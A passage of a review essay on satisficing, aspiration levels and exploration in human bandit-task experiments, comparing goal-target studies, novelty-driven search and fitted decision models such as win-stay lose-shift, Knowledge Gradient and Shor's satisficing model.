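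Simon's aspiration level belongs to the person but adjusts to experience, so it fits neither view exactly. Of the foraging models here, only the one with decay has a threshold that changes during the task. The threshold falls each time a person chooses the same arm again and goes back up when they leave. This model fits better than the fixed-threshold model on AIC but worse on BIC. A person who behaved this way would become less demanding the longer they stayed with an arm that gave high rewards, whereas Simon expected success to make people more demanding.

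## What happens to exploration when people are given a different target?

The threshold in a fitted foraging model could be a habit of leaving, a running average of past rewards, or a standard the person is trying to meet. If it is a standard, giving people a higher target without changing the payoffs should make them explore more.

Management researchers have long made the same prediction about firms. According to the behavioral theory of the firm, which Richard Cyert and James March set out in 1963, managers look for something new when results fall short of their aspirations and otherwise carry on as before. Only a little over half the studies in a 2018 review by Posen and colleagues found that falling short leads to more search, according to the manuscript *Aspiration Levels and Exploration-Exploitation*. The manuscript tests the prediction in four experiments with a bandit task.

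The anonymous manuscript is probably an earlier version of *How Do Performance Goals Influence Exploration-Exploitation Choices?* (Raveendran, Srikanth and colleagues, 2023), because both address the same question, propose the same mechanism and change the payoffs partway through. The published figures may differ from the ones below.

### Three arms and two targets

Participants played a research manager who invests in one of three product platforms in each of 50 rounds. The platforms paid 25, 20 and 15 virtual dollars on average, and each payoff could be up to 10 dollars above or below its platform's average. Participants were told to aim to earn more than the previous manager. The high-target group was told that he had earned $1,250, or $25 per round, which equaled the best platform's average payoff. The moderate-target group was told that he had earned $1,000, or $20 per round, which equaled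 the middle platform's average.

There was no bonus for reaching the target, so people could not have been responding to one. The five highest earners each received a $10 gift certificate, whatever their target.

In Study 1, 193 people recruited online played 50 rounds with payoffs that stayed the same throughout. The table shows the average number of times they chose each arm. The figures for the middle arm are 50 minus the choices of the other arms.

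| | High target ($25) | Moderate target ($20) |
|---|---|---|
| Best arm | 29.1 | 26.3 |
| Middle arm | 13.0 | 13.8 |
| Worst arm | 7.9 | 9.9 |
| Total earnings | $1,108.50 | $1,083.10 |

People with the high target chose the best arm more often and the worst arm less often than people with the moderate target (p < 0.001 for both). Nearly everyone in the high-target group was missing the target, which was more than two and a half standard deviations above their average earnings, while most people in the moderate-target group beat theirs. If missing a target makes people explore more, the high-target group should have explored more, but by this measure it explored less.

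One weakness of this measure is that the researchers count choices of the best arm as exploitation and choices of the worst arm as exploration, even though participants didn't know which arm was which. Someone who wrongly believes that the middle arm is best and stays with it is exploiting. The result therefore shows that people with the high target found the best arm more reliably or stuck to it more consistently, but they might still have switched arms as often as everyone else.

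### Sorting payoffs into successes and failures

The researchers draw on Simon's division of payoffs into satisfactory and unsatisfactory ones, and propose that people learn from whether a payoff is satisfactory, not from its exact amount. Under a high target, almost every payoff from a poor arm is unsatisfactory, so people soon learn to avoid it. Under a moderate target, some of the same arm's payoffs are satisfactory, so it is harder to tell that the arm is poor.

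They illustrate this with two arms. The better arm pays between 0.5 and 1.5 and the worse arm between 0 and 1, with all amounts in each range equally likely. With a target of 1, the better arm succeeds 50% of the time and the worse arm never does. With a target of 0.75, the success rates are 75% and 25%. A person tries each arm equally often, then chooses the one with more successes, or picks at random if they tie.

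Suppose the person has tried each arm twice. Under the high target, the worse arm has failed both times. The person can choose it only if the better arm has also failed both times, and even then will choose it only half the time:

P(choose worse arm) = 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%

Under the moderate target, each arm may have succeeded zero, one or two times. The worse arm is ahead with probability 13/256, and the arms are tied with probability 54/256:

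P(choose worse arm) = 13/256 + ½ × 54/256 ≈ 15.6%

Continuing the calculation shows how the difference grows with experience.

| Tries of each arm | Chance of choosing the worse arm, high target | Chance of choosing the worse arm, moderate target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 12.5% | 15.6% |
| 3 | 6.3% | 10.4% |
| 6 | 0.8% | 3.4% |

The better arm's success rate is 50 percentage points higher under both targets. The high target helps only because the worse arm always fails, so luck can't make it look good. A low target would help just as much. With a target of 0.5, the better arm always succeeds and the worse arm succeeds half the time, which again gives a 12.5% chance of choosing the worse arm after two tries of each. On this account, how much a target helps depends on where it falls within the arms' payoffs.

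Sorting also discards information. After two tries of each arm, someone who added up the actual payoffs would choose the worse arm only 4.2% of the time, less often than someone using either target. A target could therefore impair learning if it led people to ignore the amounts. None of the four studies included a group without a target, so they can't show whether the high target helped people or the moderate one hindered them.

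To extend the idea to three arms, the researchers simulated 500,000 agents with each target. Each agent scored a success as +1 and a failure as −1, updated the chosen arm's value using the delta rule with a learning rate of 0.5, and always chose the arm with the highest value. Agents with the high target chose the best arm more often and the worst arm less often, and people later showed the same pattern.

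These agents have an aspiration level, but they are not satisficers, because they use it only to score payoffs and then choose the arm with the highest score. An agent leaves an arm that succeeds most of the time if another has a higher score. So even if the researchers are right about how a target affects learning, the agents in their model still choose by comparing arms.

### Is sorting the right explanation?

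The choices in Study 1 fit the sorting account fairly well. The researchers put the three arms' success rates at about 55%, 30% and 5% under the high target, and at 80%, 55% and 30% under the moderate one. Under the high target, the worst arm almost always fails, but the target does little to help people tell the best arm from the middle one. After two tries of each, a learner who counts successes would choose the middle arm over the best about 31% of the time under either target. The groups in the study likewise differed by 2.0 choices of the worst arm but only 0.8 choices of the middle arm.

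If the best arm had paid a person an average of $10 more than the worst arm, the odds of choosing the best arm were about 1.2 times as high under the moderate target and 1.7 times as high under the high target. The larger effect under the high target is consistent with that target making the difference in payoffs clearer.

But people who paid more attention to payoffs would also respond this way. In goal-setting research, which the manuscript discusses, challenging goals increase effort and persistence. In softmax, more attention to payoffs would appear as a higher β. If a softmax chooser knows the three average payoffs and β rises just enough to add 2.8 choices of the best arm, the chooser makes 1.0 fewer choices of the middle arm and 1.8 fewer of the worst. These are almost the same as the observed differences of 0.8 and 2.0. We therefore can't tell from Study 1 whether the target changes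 how people score payoffs or makes them try harder.

People with the high target did not respond significantly more to the difference between the best arm and the middle one. If they had been trying harder, they should have responded more to that difference too, so this is some evidence for sorting. But the estimate is imprecise, and it was in the direction that extra effort would predict.

### When the best arm stops being the best

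In the other three studies, the payoffs changed after round 30 without warning, although participants knew that changes were possible. Before the change, the results matched those of Study 1. The researchers predicted that people with the high target would adapt more slowly, because they had learned to avoid the worst arm and so would rarely find out that it had improved.

In Study 2, with 200 students at an American university, the average payoffs of the three arms changed from 25, 20 and 15 to 20, 15 and 25. Study 3 repeated this online with 73 people and continued for 30 more rounds. In Study 4, with 77 students in Singapore, the worst arm's average payoff rose from 15 to 30 and the other two stayed the same. The table shows choices per 20 rounds.

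| Study and rounds | Arm | High target | Moderate target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, rounds 31–50 | Former best, now pays 20 | 10.8 | 8.1 |
| | Former worst, now pays 25 | 5.0 | 7.5 |
| Study 3, rounds 31–50 | Former best, now pays 20 | 11.5 | 7.2 |
| | Former worst, now pays 25 | 4.1 | 8.0 |
| Study 3, rounds 61–80 | Former worst, now pays 25 | 13.8 | 10.1 |
| Study 4, rounds 31–50 | Former best, still pays 25 | 13.0 | 7.4 |
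| | Former worst, now pays 30 | 3.3 | 8.1 |

In all three studies, people with the high target stayed longer with the arm that had been best and earned less in the 20 rounds after the change. In Study 3 they averaged $399 over those rounds, about what they would have earned by choosing at random. They eventually adapted, and by rounds 61–80 they were choosing the new best arm more often than the moderate-target group, as they had with the old best arm before the change.

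Adapting slowly cost the high-target group little. When the averages before and after the change are added together, this group earned slightly more over the first 50 rounds than the moderate-target group in each study, with totals of $1,058 and $1,050 in Study 2, $1,068 and $1,058 in Study 3, and $1,151 and $1,145 in Study 4. It had gained more in the 30 stable rounds than it lost in the next 20. If the change had come earlier, or if there had been several changes, the high-target group could have earned less overall.

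### Did the moderate target make people settle?

The moderate-target group chose the best arm less often, but satisficing doesn't explain this well. With a target of $20, the middle arm is good enough, and someone who finds it first has no reason to look further. If people were satisficing, most of the choices lost by the best arm should have gone to the middle arm, but it gained only 0.8 of the 2.8.

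The other 2.0 went to the worst arm, which falls short of both targets. A satisficer aiming for $20 should rarely choose this arm, since two better arms meet that target. A satisficer aiming for $25 should choose it more often, because the best arm's running average would be below $25 about half the time, and a satisficer following the simplest rule would then choose at random. People did the opposite, and those with the $20 target chose the worst arm more often than those with the $25 target.

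The changes in payoffs provide a sharper test, although the researchers did not design them as one. In Studies 2 and 3, the former best arm's average payoff fell to $20, which was still good enough for people with the moderate target but not for those with the high one. Satisficers with the high target should therefore have left the arm sooner. Instead, people with the high target stayed with it longer, by 2.7 choices in Study 2 and 4.4 in Study 3. This is hard to reconcile with any rule in which people adopt the target as their aspiration level and leave an arm when its payoff falls below that level.

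One comparison is more favorable to satisficing. People with the high target chose the former best arm 13.0 times after the change in Study 4, where it still met their target, and 10.8 times in Study 2, where it no longer did. (The manuscript gives 7.4 for Study 2 when comparing the studies, but its results for Study 2 give 10.8, which fits the reported test.) However, anyone who tracks an arm's payoffs, satisficer or not, will be more inclined to leave when those payoffs fall. The two studies also took place in different countries, with no random assignment between them.

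People may have applied the target to their total earnings instead of to each arm. Someone comfortably above $20 per round might choose less carefully, while someone below $25 keeps concentrating. This is satisficing about effort. It predicts the moderate-target group's extra choices of the worst arm, and also that the group will notice sooner, if only by accident, when that arm improves. The researchers recorded how long each choice took, so they could check whether people chose faster after beating the target.

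The instructions may also have affected people's beliefs about the arms. People told that a predecessor averaged $25 could infer that at least one platform pays about that much, and a maximizer would use this information. This could explain why people in Study 4 were content with an arm that paid $25 when another paid $30, but not why people in Studies 2 and 3 stayed with an arm that had dropped to $20. An experimenter could remove the problem by telling everyone the same thing about the previous manager and assigning each person's target at random.

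All four studies used the same two targets. A target of $15 would be especially informative because the explanations predict different results. The best arm would always meet the target and the worst would miss it nearly half the time, so a person who sorts payoffs should identify the best arm about as well as with a target of $25. A person who satisfices should settle for almost any arm, and a person who relaxes after beating an easy target should be more careless than with either of the targets already used.

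The researchers acknowledge that their result may not hold for targets above every available arm, which they did not test. If every payoff is a failure, sorting payoffs into successes and failures gives a person no way to tell the arms apart. In these studies, half the payoffs from the best arm met even the high target.

### Experiments in which higher standards increased exploration

Other experiments agree better with the traditional view. *Impact of the Aspiration Level in Exploration Scenarios*, a conference poster by Danwitz and von Helversen, describes a bandit task in which people were told in every round that the same number of points counted as a good result, but the arms were rich, medium or poor. People switched between arms significantly more when the arms were poor and the target was therefore hard to reach. They performed best when the target was moderately difficult.

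Satisficers would be expected to behave this way, but the experiment changed the payoffs and not the target, so people may only have been responding to poor arms that gave lower rewards than they expected. Danwitz and von Helversen also asked people how much they generally tend to satisfice or maximize, and the answers did not predict how often they switched.

The poster and the four target studies also measure different things. Someone determined to find the best arm might switch a lot at first and then settle on it, so they would both switch more and choose the best arm more often. The manuscript reports no switching rates, but its data would show whether people with the high target did this.

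*How Mixed Performance Feedback Shapes Exploration* (Lauenstein, Newark and Baumann, 2025) reports an experiment in which the standard came from another person's results. People who heard about a high-performing peer explored more than people who heard about a low-performing one. The exception was people with a strong tendency to see themselves favorably. They explored about as little after hearing about a high performer as others did after hearing about a low one. Lauenstein and colleagues attribute this to mixed feedback. They suggest that as people improve, a comparison with a high performer becomes more open to interpretation, and some people interpret it as success.

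This complicates the sorting account, in which the target alone determines what counts as a success. It also makes the contrast with the four target studies harder to explain, since they too used another person's earnings as the standard. *How Do Performance Goals Influence Exploration-Exploitation Choices?* attributes such conflicts to the kind of task. Challenging goals improved performance when people had to learn which of a few given options was best, whereas earlier work had found that such goals harm performance when people have to search for new options. The distinction is plausible, but it can't explain Danwitz and von Helversen's results, which come from a bandit task.

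The effect also depends on how a model uses the target. In *Playing the Lottery of a Lifetime*, higher aspirations made simulated learners explore more in a standard bandit task, because the target changed how rewarding each payoff was without dividing payoffs into two classes. For example, a learner might value untried arms at zero and score each payoff by how far it is above or below the target. If the target is high, every arm the learner tries gets a negative score, so the untried arms look better.

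### Exploring when there is nothing better to find

People might also explore less, whatever their target, because they have no hope of finding anything better. *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* (Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) varied this hope directly. Participants moved through a network of 58 images by clicking one of three disks under each image, and had to reach a goal image five times. They knew there were three goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, but not where they were.

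Reaching a goal took five or six correct clicks in a row. Along the way, one disk led to a set of 50 images that contained no goal. At each of these images, one disk always led back to the main route, and the other two led to a random other image in the set. The researchers arranged the network so that everyone would, in practice, find the same goal location every time, but its value differed from person to person. On their first success, 21 people found the 2-franc goal and knew there were better ones, 19 found the 3-franc goal, and 17 found the 4-franc goal and had nothing to gain by searching further.

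People explored less when they had found a more valuable goal. The goal's value correlated at about −0.5 with both the number of clicks they took to return to it and the share of time they spent among the 50 random images. But some people who had found the 4-franc goal kept exploring those images, and people who had found the 2-franc goal did not reduce their searching between the second trip and the fifth.

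Modirshanechi and colleagues excluded four people who made more than three times as many clicks as their group's average, judging that they weren't paying attention. Three of the four had found the 4-franc goal. If those three were exploring out of interest, the study understates how much people explore when they have nothing to gain, and overstates how much exploration depends on the hope of gaining more.

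Both satisficers and maximizers would show this decline in exploration. A satisficer would stop at a 4-franc goal because it meets any aspiration level the task allows, but might keep looking after a 2-franc goal, which meets only a modest one. A maximizer would also have a reason to look further with 2 francs but not with 4. The decline therefore supports satisficing only against models in which people explore regardless of what they have found.

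The exploration that remained counts against both satisficing and maximizing income, because someone who knows they have found the best possible reward can't be looking for a better one. The 2-franc group's persistence also fits poorly with Simon's account, in which the aspiration level falls when search keeps failing. Still, four more trips may be too few to make people give up, and they had reason to believe the better goals could be found.

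To find out what drew people to the random images, the researchers compared four learning models. In three of them, a person gets an internal reward for novelty (images they have rarely seen), surprise (images they did not expect) or information gain (images that change their beliefs about where the disks lead). The fourth has no internal reward. The novelty model was the best in all three groups. It predicted more than 60% of clicks on the fifth trip, compared with 33% for guessing.

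Information gain fades as a person learns how the network works, but the 50 random images stay fairly novel for a long time because a person sees each one so rarely. Novelty seeking can therefore explain exploration that doesn't decline. None of the four models had an aspiration level, so the comparison doesn't test satisficing directly. In the models, the strength of the internal reward could also vary with the value of the goal a person had found, so their success is not separate evidence that hope drives exploration. The models have about 30 parameters, and the researchers regard them more as summaries of behavior than as theories of how people think.

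The task also differs from a bandit task in ways that could increase exploration. A bandit player can return to a good arm with a single choice, but these participants had to remember a route. Only 30 of the 57 reproduced the whole path when they drew the network afterwards, so some of the wandering may have been due to forgetting the route. The novelty of the 50 unfamiliar images could also have encouraged exploration, and bandit tasks have no equivalent of these images. But if novelty means how rarely a person has encountered something, the arm they choose least often is always the most novel. Novelty seeking could then explain why some of Zid and colleagues' participants favored the worse alternative when they left an arm, and why people with either target in Study 1 were still trying the worst arm in about one round in six.

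## Which strategy wins when several are fitted to the same choices?

Most of the experiments so far tested one or two predictions at a time. Another approach is to fit many strategies to the same choices and count how many people each one fits best.

In June 2021, two researchers did this with 215 American college students, who each played 30 games online. In every game, they drew tickets from two or three boxes of 1,000. Any number of red tickets from 0 to 1,000 was equally likely in each box, and the rest were blue. A red ticket paid 50 cents and a blue one nothing. Each ticket went back into its box after being drawn, so the box's chance of paying stayed the same throughout a game. Some students knew that a game would last 25 draws. For the others, it had a 4% chance of ending after each draw, which also gives an average of 25. The screen showed how many red and blue tickets the student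 had drawn from each box, so this task required much less memory than Zid and colleagues' card decks.

The students chose the best box on 59% to 73% of draws, depending on the version, which was 9 or 10 percentage points less often than an optimal player would. They often chose a box with a lower expected payoff than another (18% to 30% of the time, compared with 3% to 6% for an optimal player), but they don't seem to have been looking for information. When two boxes had the same expected payoff and the students had not just used the less known one, they chose that box less than 20% of the time. An optimal player would always choose it, except on the last draw.

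### Fourteen strategies, then three more

The researchers fitted 14 strategies to each student's choices and picked a winner by BIC. With about 750 choices per student, BIC penalized each extra parameter by about 6.6 points.

Seven of the strategies were strict, so they usually allowed only one choice, apart from random slips. They included optimal play, taking the box with the highest expected payoff, judging each box by its last few tickets, never switching, and leaving a box after a certain number of failures in a row. The other seven gave each box a probability of being chosen. These included the delta rule with softmax, Thompson sampling, ε-greedy, which picks at random on a small share of choices and otherwise takes the box that looks best, and a looser win-stay lose-shift, with one probability of switching after a success and another after a failure.

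Three of these are crude satisficing strategies. Win-stay lose-shift treats one success as good enough. Leaving after a run of failures allows more failures, and can resemble a threshold on a learned value. For example, someone who values a box at 1, learns at a rate of 0.3 and leaves when the value falls below 0.4 will leave after three failures in a row. Never switching is the extreme case, in which anything is good enough. But no candidate kept a running value for the current box and compared it with an aspiration level, as the simplest satisficer and the foraging model do. No candidate included an uncertainty bonus either, although optimal play and Thompson sampling both take uncertainty into account.

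Win-stay lose-shift fitted the most students best. However, it allows only the last ticket to matter, and students became less willing to switch as a game went on. In the two-box games without a fixed length, they left after 33% of failures in draws 2 to 10 but after only 11% beyond draw 25. The researchers therefore added three strategies. One was win-stay lose-shift with switching that declines over time. The other two compare the boxes and add a bias toward the last one chosen. With two boxes, the biased version of value learning is

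P(stay) = 1 / (1 + e^(−λ(V_current − V_other + b)))

Here λ plays the same role as β in softmax, and b is the bias, which can't be negative. Suppose the current box is worth 0.3, the other is worth 0.5 and λ is 5. The chance of staying is then 27% without a bias and 62% with b = 0.3.

| Strategy | Students, original 14 | Students, with three more |
|---|---|---|
| Win-stay lose-shift | 109 | 5 |
| Value learning | 66 | 20 |
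| Softmax on expected payoff | 19 | 6 |
| Value learning with a bias | – | 91 |
| Softmax on expected payoff with a bias | – | 77 |
| Win-stay lose-shift, declining | – | 10 |
| All others | 21 | 6 |

Win-stay lose-shift described half the students in the original analysis but 2% in a reanalysis of the same choices. It seems to have led at first because it was one of the few candidate strategies that treated the current box differently from the other boxes.

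Since the researchers designed the new strategies after seeing the data, the fit might have been specific to these students. In 2024 they ran a shorter three-box version with 59 new people. A biased strategy fitted 43 of them best, even with two models from outside bandit research added to the comparison.

This is evidence that most people in the task compared the boxes and were reluctant to switch, but it is weaker evidence against thresholds. While a student stays with one box, the remembered value of the other doesn't change, so V_other − b is constant and works exactly like a threshold. The two accounts differ only between runs, because someone who compares the boxes will be harder to satisfy after leaving a good box than after leaving a bad one. The data are public, so anyone could fit the foraging model to them and check.

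### Planning one step ahead

Zhang and Yu (2013), in *Forgetful Bayes and myopic planning*, compared models of how people learn and of how they choose. They used data from 451 people at the University of Amsterdam, who each played 20 four-armed games of 15 choices. Each arm's chance of giving a reward was fixed within a game.

One of the learning models correctly assumes that the arms are fixed. In the other, which Zhang and Yu call forgetful, each arm has a probability γ of staying the same from one choice to the next and otherwise gets a new chance of paying. The learner's estimate of an arm they are not choosing then moves steadily back toward what they expect of arms in general:

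new estimate = γ × old estimate + (1 − γ) × general expectation

The fitted γ was 0.81, as if people believed that an arm changed about every five choices. Their fitted general expectation was about 0.38, below the true average of 0.5. With these values, a person's estimate for an arm falls from 0.7 to 0.49 after five choices of other arms. Once the estimates for all the neglected arms have drifted close to 0.38, comparing the current arm with them is almost the same as comparing it with a threshold.

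Zhang and Yu combined these learning models with optimal play, ε-greedy and a rule called Knowledge Gradient, and also tested strict win-stay lose-shift, which needs no learning model. Knowledge Gradient calculates what the player could gain from one more exploratory choice, on the assumption that they will take the best-looking arm ever after. Each arm's score is

expected payoff + (later choices) × (expected rise in the best estimate)

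Suppose a player correctly assumes that each arm's chance of success is fixed, expects 0.5 from an untried arm, and would raise that estimate to 0.6 after one success. The player's best arm has succeeded in two of three tries, so its estimate is 4/7, or 0.571. Trying a new arm lowers the expected reward on the current choice by 0.071. It also has a 50% chance of a success, which would make the new arm the best by 0.029, so it raises the expected reward on each later choice by 0.014. The player therefore explores if more than five choices will follow.

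If the best arm has instead paid three times in four tries, its estimate is 0.625. One success would raise an untried arm's estimate to only 0.6, so no single result could make the player switch. The rule therefore assigns exploring a value of zero, even with a hundred choices left, when an optimal player would explore further. A Knowledge Gradient player with one good arm and several untried ones will thus stay as long as the good arm's estimate is at least 0.6. The player is trying to maximize, but does so short-sightedly, and the resulting behavior looks like satisficing with an aspiration level of 0.6.

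Knowledge Gradient with forgetful learning matched people's choices best in games that Zhang and Yu held out from fitting. Its advantage was barely significant over Knowledge Gradient that assumes fixed arms (p = 0.048) and clearer over forgetful ε-greedy (p = 0.0001). They plotted the average agreement but did not report the numbers. When they fitted each person separately, forgetful ε-greedy came close to Knowledge Gradient overall, doing better than it early in a game and worse later.

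The scoring may have favored Knowledge Gradient. Zhang and Yu averaged the probabilities that a model assigned to people's actual choices, which rewards overconfidence. A model that assigns 100% to one arm and is right 70% of the time scores 0.70. A model that assigns a realistic 70% to the same arm and 10% to each of the other three scores only 0.52. Guo and Yu (2019), in *Human learning and decision-making in the bandit task*, describe the original Knowledge Gradient rule as deterministic, so it probably had this advantage over ε-greedy.

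Zhang and Yu's 2013 comparison did not include softmax. Guo and Yu added it, gave Knowledge Gradient some decision noise to make the comparison fair, and tested both on 107 students in San Diego. Softmax predicted choices better than Knowledge Gradient with either Bayesian learning model (p < 0.001). A learning model that forgets older outcomes again predicted choices better than the delta rule or a model that assumes fixed reward rates. The 2013 finding about how people learn was therefore replicated, but the evidence that they plan one step ahead did not hold up once the simpler softmax rule was included.

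Guo and Yu also found a reason why people might stay with mediocre arms. They told students how good the arms in each environment tended to be and showed them samples. At the end of each game, 32 of the students estimated the payoff rate of any arm they had never tried. In three of the four environments, the estimates were significantly too low, and they hardly differed between rich and poor environments. If the current arm pays off half the time and a person expects 45% from the others, staying seems better even when the others really pay off 67% of the time. That person would look like a satisficer even though they are comparing arms.

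### A single switch from exploring to exploiting

The Amsterdam data came from *A Bayesian analysis of human decision-making on bandit problems* (Steyvers, Lee and Wagenmakers, 2009). A Bayesian comparison penalizes flexible models differently from AIC or BIC because it averages the likelihood over all the parameter values considered plausible in advance, instead of using only the highest likelihood.

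For example, suppose a person's choices match a rule 8 times out of 10, and the model has one parameter, the probability of following the rule. At the best value, 0.8, the likelihood is 0.0067, which is 6.9 times the likelihood under coin flipping. If every value from 0 to 1 was equally plausible beforehand, the average likelihood is 0.0020, which is only 2.1 times the likelihood under coin flipping. Most of the model's advantage disappears because it could also have fitted many other patterns of choices.

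According to Zhang and Yu, Steyvers and colleagues described people as switching from exploring to exploiting at a distinct point as they learned about the arms. *Psychological models of human and optimal performance in bandit problems* (Lee and three co-authors, 2011) developed the idea further by treating exploring and exploiting as latent states, which a researcher can't observe and has to infer from the choices. Later researchers have cited the work as evidence for directed exploration.

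A person who explores for a while and then settles also behaves like Simon's house seller. Whether this counts as satisficing depends on what triggers the switch. If people switch after a set number of choices, the quality of what they have found shouldn't affect when they switch. A satisficer would switch on the second choice in a game where the first two payoffs were good, and on the tenth in a game where every arm did badly at first. A model with one switching point for all games can't represent this difference, but it may still fit a satisficer's choices fairly well by using their average switching point. It would be easy to let the switching point depend on early payoffs and see whether the fit improves.

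### A contest that satisficing won

In one comparison that included real aspiration-level models, they came first. Shor's *Learning to Respond* (2001) used an experiment he ran with three colleagues. People controlled a slider from 0 to 100 for ten minutes and saw a new payoff every second. They didn't know that the slider set the quantity a monopolist sells, what payoffs were possible, or when the payoffs might change.

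At first, the payoff for quantity q was 3q − (3/80)q², which peaks at 60 points when q is 40. For 56 people, the payoffs changed after seven minutes. The peak moved to 100 points at a quantity of 60, and the payoff for 40 rose to about 89. For another 22 people, the payoffs changed after five minutes, and only for quantities of 45 and above. The peak moved to 80 points at a quantity of 60, while 40 still earned 60 points.

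In Shor's satisficing model, the aspiration level moves part of the way toward each payoff. A player whose payoff meets the level always repeats the choice. If the payoff falls short, the model divides the probability of repeating the choice by 1 + β × shortfall, so with β = 0.1 a shortfall of 10 points halves it. The level also has a small chance in each period of jumping to a random value in the range of possible payoffs. A second model, evolving aspirations, differs in that payoffs above the level strengthen a choice gradually.

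Most of the rival models were versions of reinforcement learning in which each quantity builds up a score from its past payoffs and players choose quantities with probabilities proportional to their scores. Shor grouped the quantities into ten options and measured the squared distance between each model's probabilities and people's choices, where a smaller distance means a better fit.

| Model | Fitted to each person | Fitted to all 56 at once | Predicting the other 22 |
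|---|---|---|---|
| Satisficing | 0.554 | 0.757 | 0.816 |
| Evolving aspirations | 0.575 | 0.795 | 0.829 |
| Reinforcement, with forgetting and random exploration | 0.620 | 0.836 | 0.861 |
| Reinforcement, with a moving reference point | 0.695 | 0.794 | 0.914 |
| Equal chance of every option | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.900 |

The satisficing model fitted the choices of at least three quarters of the 56 participants better than any rival model without an aspiration level. Many of them also told the experimenters informally that they had worked out what a good payoff was and then tried to keep getting it.

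But contentment can't explain how people coped with the changes. The typical player in both groups found the new best quantity by occasionally interrupting a good run to sweep through the whole range. A satisfied player had no reason to do this when 40 still earned 60 points, and even less reason when it earned 89. The model reproduces these sweeps only through random jumps in its aspiration level, which came about once every 40 seconds for the median person. The jumps are a form of random exploration, and Simon's account includes nothing like them.

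The scores don't show clearly whether the satisficing model is better at describing how people settle or how they respond to a change. With one set of parameters for all 56 people, it scored best before the change, but five of the nine other models scored better afterward. In the smaller group, two reinforcement models with reference points predicted choices slightly better than the satisficing model before the change, but the satisficing model predicted them best afterward.

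A slider stays where it is until someone moves it, so a person who did nothing for a minute was recorded as making the same choice 60 times. The satisficing model can repeat a choice with certainty after one good payoff. The reinforcement models can't, and Shor did not give any of them a term for perseveration. Given the result for win-stay lose-shift in the ticket experiment, Shor should have included a reinforcement model with such a term in the comparison.

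### Contentment or habit?

Perseveration, the habit of repeating a choice, is the main rival explanation whenever a satisficing model fits well. The students who drew tickets were more likely to choose a box if they had just used it, even when every box had the same record of successes and failures and the last ticket had failed. That looks like habit, but a satisficer who judges only the current box would also favor it if it was good enough.

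Satisficing and a habit of repeating choices should lead to different behavior when every box has a poor record. If two boxes have each paid once in eight draws, a satisficer with any ordinary standard will be at least as ready to leave the current box as to stay, while a person with a habit of repeating will stay as usual. An experimenter could also, for example, move the boxes around the screen between draws, which should weaken a habit of clicking in the same place without changing a person's aspiration level.

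A fitted threshold can reflect a habit of staying rather than an aspiration. In the two-box games without a fixed length, students stayed after 94% of successes and 79% of failures. Suppose that only the last ticket counts, so the current box is worth 1 after a success and 0 after a failure. The foraging model's formula for staying then matches both rates only if β = 1.43 and the threshold is −0.93. This threshold can't be an aspiration, because even the worst possible payoff, 0, is above it. It is negative only because students usually stayed after a failure.

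When payoffs are 0 or 1 and only the last payoff counts, every aspiration level between 0 and 1 also amounts to win-stay lose-shift, so researchers can't tell which level a person has, or whether they have one at all, however much data they collect. With payoffs from 1 to 10, choices can distinguish some levels, since after a 5 someone with a level of 4 stays and someone with a level of 7 leaves.

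### When the average person doesn't exist

Even when one strategy fits a group's choices best, members of the group may behave in opposite ways. If half the players always leave an option after a failure and half never do, the group leaves half the time, and a model in which every player leaves with probability one half will match that average perfectly.

*Widely used bandit tasks elicit diverging belief updating phenotypes in healthy adults* (Kiely, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied 120 adults, using a model that estimates how much people rely on the latest evidence as they become more confident about which option is best. The best policy is to rely on it less as confidence grows. In a two-armed bandit, and in a three-armed one with losses, average reliance hardly changed with confidence, but some people relied on new evidence less as they grew confident and others relied on it more. In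 the version with losses, 22 of the 53 people analyzed relied on it more, and they performed worse. With two arms, doing so made no difference to performance.

In *Modeling Human Performance in Restless Bandits with Particle Filters*, Yi, Steyvers and Lee (2009) also found large differences between people in how well they did and how often they switched arms. They accounted for most of these differences with one simple model, a particle filter, which represents a person's beliefs by a small set of guesses about the current state of the arms. People who behave differently may therefore be using the same strategy with different settings.

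Fitting each person separately, as in the ticket experiment, avoids averaging people who behave in opposite ways. But counting how many people each model fits best ignores whether a second model fits a person almost as well. It also assumes that each person keeps one strategy. Zhang and Yu found that ε-greedy fits better early in a game and Knowledge Gradient fits better later, which suggests that some people may switch.

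### Checking a winner by simulation

Two checks can catch some of these problems. The first, model recovery, tests whether the comparison can identify the right model. The researcher simulates players who follow each candidate model, fits all the candidates to the simulated choices, and counts how often the model that produced the data wins. If simulated satisficers are regularly identified as comparers with a habit, then a win for the comparer model in real people's choices is weak evidence against satisficing.

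Kiely and colleagues ran this test, and their model usually won on data it had generated. Zhang and Yu did part of it by fitting their models to the choices of a simulated optimal player. They recovered the player's beliefs about the arms almost exactly, but Knowledge Gradient, a short-sighted planner, matched over 90% of the player's choices, so it would be hard to distinguish from an optimal planner using their data.

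The other check is posterior simulation, in which the model plays the task from the beginning, using parameter values estimated from people's choices. Ordinary fitting predicts each choice from what the person actually did before, so it overrates models that simply repeat the previous choice. Students in the two-box games without a fixed length switched on 12% of draws, so a model that always predicts the same box as the previous draw would be right 88% of the time, but in a simulation it would never leave the first box.

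Zhang and Yu compared simulated and real players on four patterns, including how often they stayed after a success and how often they tried the least known arm. Forgetful Knowledge Gradient followed the trends best but did not match how often people stayed with a successful arm. In Shor's simulations, only the satisficing model reproduced the spread of people's choices. Guo and Yu simulated earnings and switching after a loss. The ticket researchers used the strategies fitted to their first group to predict how the 2024 group would behave, with good results.

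Neither check helps with a model that was left out of the comparison. The table adds two studies from earlier sections. None of the six studies included both a threshold on the learned value of an arm and an explicit uncertainty bonus.

| Study | Task | Main rivals | Winner | Satisficing model entered? | Uncertainty bonus entered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket boxes | Two or three fixed arms | Win-stay lose-shift, value learning, optimal play | Comparison with a bias toward the last arm | Only crude ones, such as win-stay lose-shift | No |
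| Zhang and Yu | Four fixed arms | Optimal play, ε-greedy, win-stay lose-shift | Forgetful learning with Knowledge Gradient | Only win-stay lose-shift | In effect, through Knowledge Gradient |
| Guo and Yu | Four fixed arms | Knowledge Gradient, delta rule | Forgetful learning with softmax | No | In effect, through Knowledge Gradient |
| Shor | Slider with one hidden change | Reinforcement learning, evolving aspirations | Satisficing | Yes | No |
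| Zid and colleagues | Two to four drifting arms | Comparison models, with and without choice history | Foraging model on AIC, by little over the best rival | Yes, as a threshold | No |
| Gershman and Greshake Tzovaras | Two arms, safe or risky | Value alone, value with one uncertainty term | Value with both uncertainty terms | No | Yes |

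## Does settling for good enough come from limited memory and attention?

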